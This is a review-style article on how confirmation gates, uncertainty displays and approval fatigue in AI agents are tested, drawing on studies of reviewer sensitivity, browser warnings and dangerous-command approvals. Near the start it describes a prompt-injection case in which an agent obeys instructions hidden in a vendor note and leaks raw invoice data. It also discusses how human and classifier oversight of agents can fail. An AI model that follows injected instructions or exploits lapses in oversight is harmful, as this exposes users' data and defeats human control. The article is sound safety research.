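# Testing confirmation gates and uncertainty displays in AI agents

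## What is being tested, and how trust calibration is measured

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts on a user's behalf. It might search an inbox, edit files, change who can open a document, send messages or spend money. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often make the agent ask a person for approval first or show an estimate of how likely it is to be right. To test whether these steps help, researchers mostly give people a mix of good and bad requests and count how many of each they approve.

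Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a case that shows how hard it can be for a user to judge an agent's request. In it, a user has an agent reconcile invoices from suppliers and tells it to give an outside auditor nothing but the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions (a "prompt injection"), follows them, and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Some steps later, the user must approve or refuse the agent's request to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The user should refuse, but nothing in the request gives a reason to. The prompt could have looked exactly the same if the file had contained only totals, in which case the user should have approved.

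### Gates, checkpoints and uncertainty displays

The prompt in the invoice case is a confirmation gate, a point at which an agent cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. The gate works only if that person can tell a bad request from a good one and is willing to say no. Hossain and colleagues separate local violations, which a reviewer can see in the proposed action (such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient), from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. Sending report.csv is a cumulative violation, so a reviewer who sees only the prompt has to guess whether to approve it.

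A checkpoint is a pause in a multi-step task for a person to inspect the work so far or the plan ahead, to catch errors before later steps build on them. In the invoice case, a checkpoint just after the agent assembled the file would have shown the user the raw rows while the mistake was still harmless. Where to put checkpoints is a trade-off. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), existing agents typically let users confirm only at the end, so a single early error can force a complete restart, but confirming every step is tedious. A pause is both a checkpoint and a gate if the user inspects the work and the agent cannot continue without approval.

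An uncertainty display is any wording, number or mark that a system uses to show how likely it is to be wrong. Unlike a gate, it doesn't block anything. It is meant to help people look hard at the doubtful cases and spend little time on the rest. A display can be as simple as a hedge in a sentence. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built three graphical displays for a language model's answers: a single bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a separate score for each step of the argument, and red shading behind individual words, which was darker where the model's confidence in the word was lower.

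A display and a gate can work together: the display marks the requests that need careful reading, and the gate gives the reader a chance to act on what they find. Whether used together or separately, they are meant to help people go along with the agent when it is right and stop it when it is wrong. Measuring whether people do this is harder than it sounds, and much of the confusion comes from the word "trust".

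### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) is a review whose definitions later studies still use. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. It defines reliance as a behaviour. In its model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, but other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort of doing so outweighs the benefit.

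People can also rely on advice from someone they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice anyway, having decided that it is still the best option available. Similarly, a user with a low opinion of an agent might approve its actions at a confirmation gate without checking them, because a deadline is close and checking means reading a long log. A trust questionnaire would suggest that this user relies little on the agent, when in fact they rely on it heavily.

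Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after a faulty navigation system took it off course and the crew failed to intervene for 24 hours. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

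They also use two terms that are important for gates. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system instead of to the whole.

In experiments on agents, the useful definition of trust calibration is behavioural. It is how closely a person's reliance on an agent matches the agent's reliability in each case. A user might correctly believe that 97% of an agent's requests are fine, and so have perfectly calibrated trust on average, but still be unable to tell which requests make up the other 3%, which is what they need to know at a confirmation gate. In Lee and See's terms, a user who can't tell has calibration without resolution.

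An overall rise or fall in trust does not amount to calibration. An interface change that makes people more accepting will make them accept more bad requests as well as more good ones, unless it also helps them tell the two apart. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language to an AI's advice made participants follow the advice more often, and their overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations had about the same effect on how often they followed advice whether it was right or wrong. A general increase in acceptance will raise this kind of score whenever the advice is right often enough. Likewise, a warning that makes users refuse more requests of every kind has not calibrated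 their trust.

### Why an approval rate says little

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them unsafe. Two reviewers each refuse 30 requests. One refuses exactly the unsafe ones, and the other refuses at random without reading the prompts. The second reviewer has a 3% chance of refusing any given request, so they catch an average of 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 unsafe requests.

| | Reviewer who refuses the unsafe requests | Reviewer who refuses at random |
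|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused, of 30 | 30 | about 1 |
| Safe requests refused, of 970 | 0 | about 29 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Share of unsafe requests approved | 0% | about 97% |
| Share of safe requests approved | 100% | about 97% |

Both reviewers approve 97% of what they see, so a company that logs only the clicks could not tell the perfect reviewer from the useless one. Real users also approve nearly all the prompts they get. A high approval rate might mean that nobody reads the prompts, or just as easily that the agent rarely asks for anything bad.

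Records of conversations have a similar limit. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified 489,283 user replies to chatbot answers by whether the user accepted the answer, asked for support or disputed it. They note that these labels capture visible acts, not private trust or successful verification. A user who checked the claim elsewhere without saying so, found it correct and moved on would count as having simply accepted it. An approval log holds less information, usually a yes or no and a time stamp.

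The log does not show which requests were unsafe. Experimenters therefore insert planted actions, which are requests they know to be harmful or wrong, to see whether the reviewer stops them. They can then calculate separate approval rates for safe and unsafe requests.

### The two approval rates

The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that a reviewer approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless, permitted requests that a reviewer approves:

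$$\text{unsafe approval rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe requests approved}}{\text{all unsafe requests}}$$

$$\text{legitimate approval rate} = \frac{\text{safe requests approved}}{\text{all safe requests}}$$

A good reviewer approves few unsafe requests and most safe ones. Hossain and colleagues report both rates because an interface can reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything, which also stops the agent from getting anything done.

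In their own study, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each used one of four approval interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and decided on 12 requests, six benign and six malicious. With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55.0%) and 110 of 120 benign ones (91.7%). The team's own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction beside a statement of what the pending action would do. Participants using it approved far fewer unsafe requests, 29 of 120 (24.2%), but also fewer benign ones, 103 of 120 (85.8%).

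The older literature on AI advice uses other names for the same two quantities. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance and corresponds to an unsafe approval, while rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance and corresponds to refusing a legitimate request. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance. A study that reports only over-reliance cannot rule out that its participants simply became more likely to reject any advice, right or wrong.

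Merging the two rates into a single figure for accuracy can mislead, because accuracy depends on the mix of requests. Somebody who approves everything is right half the time in a test where half the requests are unsafe, and 97% of the time in the example of 1,000 requests. Of the 22 studies, 16 report accuracy in some form.

### Sensitivity and criterion

When the two approval rates move together, as they did in the ledger study, it is unclear whether reviewers got better at spotting unsafe requests or just became more inclined to refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these possibilities. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task.

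In the underlying model, each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, represented as a point on a line. Unsafe requests tend to fall further along the line than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer refuses any request that falls beyond a cut-off. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the middles of the two groups, in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the cut-off.

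Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that the reviewer refuses, and $F$ the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. These are just the two approval rates turned round: $H$ is 1 minus the unsafe approval rate, and $F$ is 1 minus the legitimate approval rate. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. So $z(0.5)$ is 0, shares above one half give positive values, and shares below one half give negative ones. A $d'$ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell unsafe requests from safe ones at all. A positive $c$ means that the reviewer wants more evidence before refusing, and so leans towards approval; a negative $c$ means a lean towards refusal.

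For a reviewer who refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, $z(0.80)$ is about 0.84 and $z(0.10)$ is about −1.28, so $d' = 0.84 + 1.28$, or about 2.12. The criterion is $c = -(0.84 - 1.28)/2$, or about 0.22, a mild lean towards approval. If the same reviewer used a neutral criterion ($c = 0$) and could tell requests apart equally well, they would refuse about 86% of unsafe requests and about 14% of safe ones.

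Given the 1,000 requests, this reviewer would refuse 24 of the 30 unsafe ones and 97 of the 970 safe ones, for an overall approval rate of 88%. The reviewer who refuses at random approves 97%, with $H$ and $F$ both equal to about 0.03, which gives a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of about 1.88. These values mean that the random reviewer cannot tell unsafe requests from safe ones and is strongly biased toward approving.

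For the perfect reviewer, $H = 1$ and $F = 0$, so the $z$ values are infinite. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count of refusals and one case to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people judged whether their teammates were AI or human, applies the correction whenever a rate is exactly 0 or 1. For the perfect reviewer, the correction gives $H^* = 30.5/31$ and $F^* = 0.5/971$, and a $d'$ of about 5.4. But the result depends on the number of requests. A participant who gets all six unsafe and all six safe requests right in a session of 12, the number in the ledger study, gets a $d'$ of only about 2.9. High values of $d'$ from short sessions are therefore hard to compare with values from long ones.

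Applied to the counts from the ledger study, the formulas give a $d'$ of 1.26 and a $c$ of 0.75 for the conventional prompt, against 1.77 and 0.19 for the ledger. Both numbers moved. Participants with the ledger told unsafe requests from safe ones better, and they were also a good deal readier to refuse. One can ask what the second change would have done without the first. With sensitivity stuck at 1.26 and the criterion at the ledger's 0.19, unsafe approvals would have fallen from 55% to about 33%, and legitimate approvals would have dropped to about 79% instead of 86%. So greater readiness to refuse could account for much of the fall in unsafe approvals, and better discrimination shows up largely in the legitimate requests that it saved. (This is a rough calculation, since it pools the decisions of 20 people as if one reviewer had made them.)

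Researchers have begun to use the same split on AI systems that act or review in a person's place. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back when they should. From one generation of DeepSeek models to the next, $d'$ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, while $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer models were more inclined to act but hardly better at recognising when they should not. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models accept or reject another system's recommendations. The paper suggests that a long record of procedural steps could make errors harder for an overseer to catch, which would lower sensitivity, or make the overseer doubt everything, which would shift the criterion towards rejection. Because the overseers are language models, the results do not carry over to human reviewers, but the question applies to any gate that comes with a long log.

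The model's formulas assume that both groups of impressions follow bell curves with equal spread, which nobody can check from a set of yes-or-no answers. They also treat all unsafe requests as equally bad. Suppose one of six unsafe requests is a ruinous payment and the other five are trivial slips. A reviewer who misses only the payment gets the same $d'$ as one who misses only a single slip, if both refuse the same share of safe requests.

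### Stated confidence and the Brier score

When a person or a system attaches a probability to a judgement, the usual summary is the Brier score. For $N$ judgements, let $p_i$ be the stated probability that judgement $i$ is right, and let $o_i$ be 1 if it turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A reviewer who is 90% confident adds $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$ to the sum when right and $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$ when wrong. A reviewer who always answers "50%" scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

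In studies of gates, the probability is normally the reviewer's confidence in their own decision. Hossain and colleagues found a score of 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the ledger. In studies of uncertainty displays, the same formula can apply to the agent, with $p_i$ as the confidence displayed and $o_i$ as whether the agent was right. This check is useful before testing a display on people, because a model's internal probabilities can be very inaccurate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), an agent picked puzzle pieces from a person's description. The model's probabilities for its own actions averaged 0.97, but 53% of its placements were correct. An agent with that accuracy that printed "97%" beside every move would have a Brier score of about 0.44, far worse than if it had always printed "50%".

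Poelitz and colleagues got more accurate confidence estimates by asking the model separately how likely each candidate piece was to be the intended one. Expected calibration error, which groups judgements by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that were right, fell from 0.44 to 0.15. The area under the curve (AUC) for the new estimates was 0.65. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new estimates were therefore much better calibrated, but they still had only modest resolution, which limited their use for finding the particular moves that were wrong.

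The Brier score combines these two properties, and it also depends on the mix of requests. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 requests in the earlier example with 97% confidence each time scores about 0.029. That is far better than any score in the ledger study, even though the reviewer has stopped no requests. A Brier score is informative when two groups have judged the same requests and their approval rates are reported with it.

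### Measures of appropriate reliance

The measures so far compare a person's decision with the truth. They leave out what the person would have decided without the AI, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as a serious gap. Someone who accepts correct advice may have weighed it and seen that it was right, or may already have held that view, in which case the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues argue that counting both as good reliance confuses judgement with coincidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise treats reliance as impossible to infer when the person's first answer agrees with the advice.

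Their solution has three steps. The participant answers alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. With right and wrong as the only possibilities, that makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. Two ratios cover the rest:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person switched to the correct advice}}{\text{cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right}}$$

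$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases in which the person kept the correct first answer}}{\text{cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1, so scoring high on both requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

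In a test of these measures, 200 people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the experimenters chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group saw only its verdict, and the other also saw the words that most influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% in the first group and 38.9% in the second, a difference at the edge of statistical significance ($p = 0.05$). Relative self-reliance did not differ detectably (71.9% and 69.5%). The highlighted words seem to have helped people accept correct advice they would otherwise have ignored, without making them noticeably more likely to accept wrong advice.

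*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two simpler measures alongside the two ratios. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's view. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. An approval rate is essentially an agreement fraction, so it has the same weakness.

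The two ratios require the user's own first answer, which rarely exists at a confirmation gate. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 took a first answer before showing the advice. At a gate, the user has given the agent a task so as not to work out each step. When the prompt about report.csv appears, the user has not yet judged whether to send that file, and sees the agent's proposal first. An experimenter could get a first answer by asking participants what the agent should do next before showing them what it proposes. But participants who have just thought through the next step would probably catch more unsafe requests than users whom a prompt interrupts in the middle of other work. Usually the user has only stated a restriction beforehand, such as "summary totals only". An experimenter can use that restriction to decide which requests are unsafe, and so compute the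 two approval rates and $d'$, but cannot tell from it how the user would have acted alone.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) raises a more basic objection to the usual definition, arguing that it lacks a proper statistical footing and can lead to contradictions. It instead defines reliance as only the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the difficulty of telling cases apart separately. It then compares the person's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task, and calculates how much the person lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and how much by failing to distinguish the cases. This is similar to the split between criterion and sensitivity, but it measures losses in payoffs. That seems an advantage for gates, since wrongly refusing an email and wrongly approving a bank transfer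 do different amounts of harm.

### Trust scales, decision time and workload

Most studies also ask participants how they felt. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale after the last review. The four ratings agreed closely with one another, but they did not follow behaviour. Average trust was 4.45 in the group without highlighted words and 4.40 in the group with them, while relative AI reliance differed by nine percentage points. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting did nothing. Such a scale measures a general attitude once the work is over, and it cannot show whether the person doubted the right cases. It is still useful for other questions, such as whether people would want to keep using the agent.

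Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick decision may not be careless and a long pause can mean careful reading, confusion or an interruption. In the ledger study, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt, 38.6 seconds with a full chronological log of events, and 33.2 seconds with the ledger. Participants decided fastest with the conventional prompt, where they also approved the most unsafe requests. But they decided faster with the ledger than with the log and approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests, though the study was too small to settle that difference. Hossain and colleagues therefore also tested whether participants had understood the requests, which helps to distinguish informed refusals from lucky ones in a way that decision time cannot. Comprehension rose from 57.1% with the conventional prompt to 81.7% with the ledger.

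The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, self-rated performance, effort and frustration. The "raw" version averages the six, usually on a range from 0 to 100, without the original's weighting step. Scores in the ledger study were 27.3 for the conventional prompt, 44.3 for the log and 43.0 for the ledger. The conventional prompt was the least demanding, but it also let the most unsafe requests through. Low workload therefore does not show that a gate works, although high workload may well lead people to stop using one properly. Participants filled in the questionnaire once, after 12 requests and about 20 minutes. A single score at the end of a session cannot show when attention began to slip, so it is a poor measure of approval fatigue,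 the decline in scrutiny as approval requests repeat. To measure that decline, experimenters have to place planted actions early and late in a long series and compare how many of each the reviewer stops.

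## Experiments on repeated approval prompts and user overload

Research on approval prompts for AI agents borrows heavily from studies of older consent dialogs and security warnings. Much of that work is about habituation, the weakening of a response as the same stimulus repeats. Habituation is one possible cause of approval fatigue, but a reviewer might also get tired, fall behind with other work, or learn from experience that the prompts are nearly always harmless. These causes call for different remedies, so it matters which of them an experiment can detect.

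### Consent dialogs and browser warnings

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, contrary to earlier findings in social psychology. People accepted more blindly the more the dialog looked like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text many programs show at installation. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the online help to judge whether people were thinking about the content.

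Their explanation is that licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. This is plausible, but they varied how the dialog looked, not how many dialogs people had seen before, so they inferred the training rather than tested it. If they are right, some users of AI agents will already have a habit of accepting when they see their first approval prompt.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, manipulated nothing. They recorded what users of the browsers Chrome and Firefox did with 25.4 million real warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. Some warnings were about malicious software, some about phishing (sites that trick people into giving away passwords), and some about certificates, which appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity. The share of warnings that users bypassed varied a great deal:

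| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded five of these six warnings most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that people ignore all warnings.

The evidence on repetition comes from Chrome's certificate warnings. The most frequent error, an untrusted issuer, made up 56.0% of them, and users bypassed it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users bypassed those 57.4% of the time. About half of the bypasses came within 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers and 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. But the two errors also differ in how much users expect them. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site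 that used to work.

Requiring extra clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome's warnings about malicious software took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed theirs more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two of the three clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. If an agent asks "Are you sure?" after every approval, the extra question may therefore change few decisions, although their study was not designed to test extra clicks.

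They also point out that bypass rates depend partly on whether the browser remembers exceptions. Firefox by default remembered a user's exception for a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose a user turns back at the warning for one site and visits another site nine times. In Firefox, the user sees two warnings and bypasses one (50%). In Chrome, the same user sees ten and bypasses nine (90%). A blanket permission similarly removes repeated approvals from an agent's log, so the approval rate can change even when the user's judgement has not.

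### Repetition over days and weeks

Experimenters have to control repetition to show that it causes inattention. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) summarises two earlier online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that did so. In the first, from 2013, participants saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. The second, from 2014, compared four frequencies of exposure and found that a higher frequency cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third. This is direct evidence that the number of prompts affects attention. Vance and colleagues object that such experiments pack an unrealistic number of dialogs into a short session, so they ran two longer experiments.

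In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They saw 260 images a day, for three seconds each, and rated the severity of the warnings among them. Twenty of the warnings always looked the same, while another twenty changed each time they appeared, with a red background, a warning symbol, a jiggle or a zoom. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as warnings repeated. Participants' eyes also rested on fewer points, with the average falling from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

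The experimenters mixed in new images of ordinary software each day. General tiredness would have weakened the response to those images too, so comparing them with the repeated warnings separates tiredness from habituation. Participants habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed. Their attention partly recovered overnight, though no more for the changing warnings than for the fixed ones. Participants had nothing to approve or refuse, so the experiment could not show whether less attention leads to worse decisions.

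In the second experiment, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones for three working weeks. They used an app store that the researchers secretly ran, which listed the permissions each app requested before installation. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, including those to delete their photos and to charge their credit card. They knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions. On average, they saw fewer than five warnings a day.

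The share of risky apps that students refused fell from 87% to 55% when the warning always looked the same, but only to 76% when its appearance changed every time.

In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each further warning in the fixed design multiplied the odds of refusing a risky app by about 0.973 (the coefficient is −0.027, and $e^{-0.027} \approx 0.973$). An average participant saw about 71 warnings, and $0.973^{71}$ is about 0.14, so starting odds of 8 to 1 in favour of refusing would fall to a little over 1 to 1, close to the 55% observed. The multiplier for the changing design was about 0.988. A night's rest or longer raised the odds again, though that estimate is imprecise.

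Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about agents. The analysis covers only the risky apps, so the students may have become worse at telling risky apps from safe ones, or just more willing to install anything. Also, nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may reasonably have concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Changing a prompt's design also only gets people to look at it. In the invoice case from the previous section, a user who looked closely at a jiggling prompt would still not have learned what was in report.csv.

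### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than app stores do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, an agent that writes code and runs commands on the user's computer, are asked to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. The article also describes a controlled study of how people respond to such prompts.

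Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

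The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
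|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed to pass both the classifier and a tester, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through, where a second check would have been most useful. Some of the commands may have been hard for anyone to recognise. A person who saw only the few requests that had passed a classifier might read them more carefully than these testers did.

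The result most relevant to fatigue is that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

### Whether individual testers became less careful

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people and do not by themselves show that people start out somewhat careful and get worse. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the command. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest from the start. People who read every prompt get through fewer of them than people who approve everything immediately, so the late group could contain more of the latter.

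Differences of this kind could produce the whole result. Suppose that careful testers always refuse 30% of dangerous commands and fast testers always refuse 2%, no matter how many prompts they have seen. If about 54% of the early group and 11% of the late group were careful, the refusal rate would fall from 17% to 5% without any tester changing their behaviour. Randomising the position would mostly solve this, as long as testers assigned a late position did not finish or drop out before reaching it.

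Chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall from 17% to 5% unless the late group was tiny. Anthropic gives no group sizes, but even if the late group had 100 people, 5 refusals would be well below the 17 expected at the earlier rate. It also seems unlikely that the later commands were much harder to recognise, since the classifier blocked them as often as the early ones. Vance and colleagues followed the same people for three weeks, on prompts that also asked for permission, and found a clear decline. These points make it likely that many of Anthropic's testers did become less careful, but how much of the fall this explains is unknown.

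### False refusals and the artificial setting

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can compute their sensitivity, $d'$, from the formulas in the previous section. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary use, their $d'$ would be about 0.78. It would be zero if they refused harmless commands at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, meaning their refusals were unrelated to danger.

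The same gap makes it hard to interpret the fall over the session, because Anthropic's figures are compatible with two explanations. If testers refused 5% of harmless commands early on and 1% later, $d'$ would be about 0.69 early and 0.68 late. The testers would then have been just as able to recognise danger after 50 prompts, and only more inclined to say yes. If false refusals instead stayed at 3% throughout, $d'$ would have fallen from about 0.93 to 0.24, as expected if people had stopped reading.

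The classifier's 89% should be reported with a false-alarm rate for the same reason, but Anthropic does not give one for this study. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial by the classifier. So the classifier does not block most of what an agent does, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the denials were mistakes.

The setting probably made the testers look worse than users working on their own code. A dangerous command can do little damage in a test environment, and a paid tester may care mainly about finishing. Akhawe and Felt describe two laboratory studies of browser warnings that had this problem. In one, by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because the laboratory felt safe or they wanted to complete the task. In the other, by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants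 clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. However, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The main finding would hold even if people working on their own code refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, because they would still approve about 59% of them. Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was more than twice as common under manual approval as under the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

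Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made the classifier the default on several of its plans, so it had an interest in the outcome. It helps that an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions and that Anthropic published the counts as well as the percentages. However, Anthropic does not say who chose the dangerous commands. If they were the kinds the classifier was built to catch, the 89% overstates its performance. This is less of a concern for the testers' low figure, since Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. A fair comparison between people and the classifier would still need commands chosen by someone with no stake in the result.

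### Habituation, tiredness and learning

Outside experiments, it is even harder to tell why approvals rise. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is an observational study of people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, the reviewers approved more and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper considers three explanations: the reviewers had learned that the agent was reliable, their backlog was growing, or approving had become a habit. It favours habit because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.556). It argues that if they had only come to trust the agent more, they would have approved more but kept inspecting the code as closely.

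This argument seems weak. A reviewer with good reason to think that an agent makes few mistakes also has good reason to spend less time looking for them. And if the agent's code improved, there would have been less to comment on. The paper accepts that some of the reduction in effort may be rational. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, likewise cautions against inferring greater trust from repeated approval, which may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

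*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several signs a company could look for in its logs to tell whether reviewers are checking less carefully. Review times might fall while approval rates stay the same, or might not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers might disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs would be useful, but some of them would also appear when an experienced reviewer has become faster. Planting actions that reviewers should reject is a better test, because a reviewer who has only become faster will still stop them.

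The best remedy depends on the cause. If habituation is the main cause, varying the prompt's appearance should help, as it did in the app store experiment. If people are tired, breaks and shifts should help, and a new design may do little. If they have correctly learned that almost every request is safe, none of these changes is likely to make much difference, and no longer asking about the safe requests is more promising.

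### A model in which asking more can catch less

When an agent asks for approval less often, more of its actions go unreviewed, and those actions can do harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes a trade-off between fatigue and security in which "always allow" settings spare the user repeated prompts but quietly widen what the agent can do unchecked. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that this trade-off disappears beyond a certain point, because further questions tire the reviewer so much that more harm gets through.

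In Turan's model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on $\ell$, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

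$C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews through which they catch every dangerous action. Each review after that lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action at the 25th review, but has a 50% chance at the 50th and a 20% chance from the 65th on.

Suppose the agent takes 100 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and $C$ is 25. The dangerous actions are spread evenly among those the reviewer sees.

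| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 |

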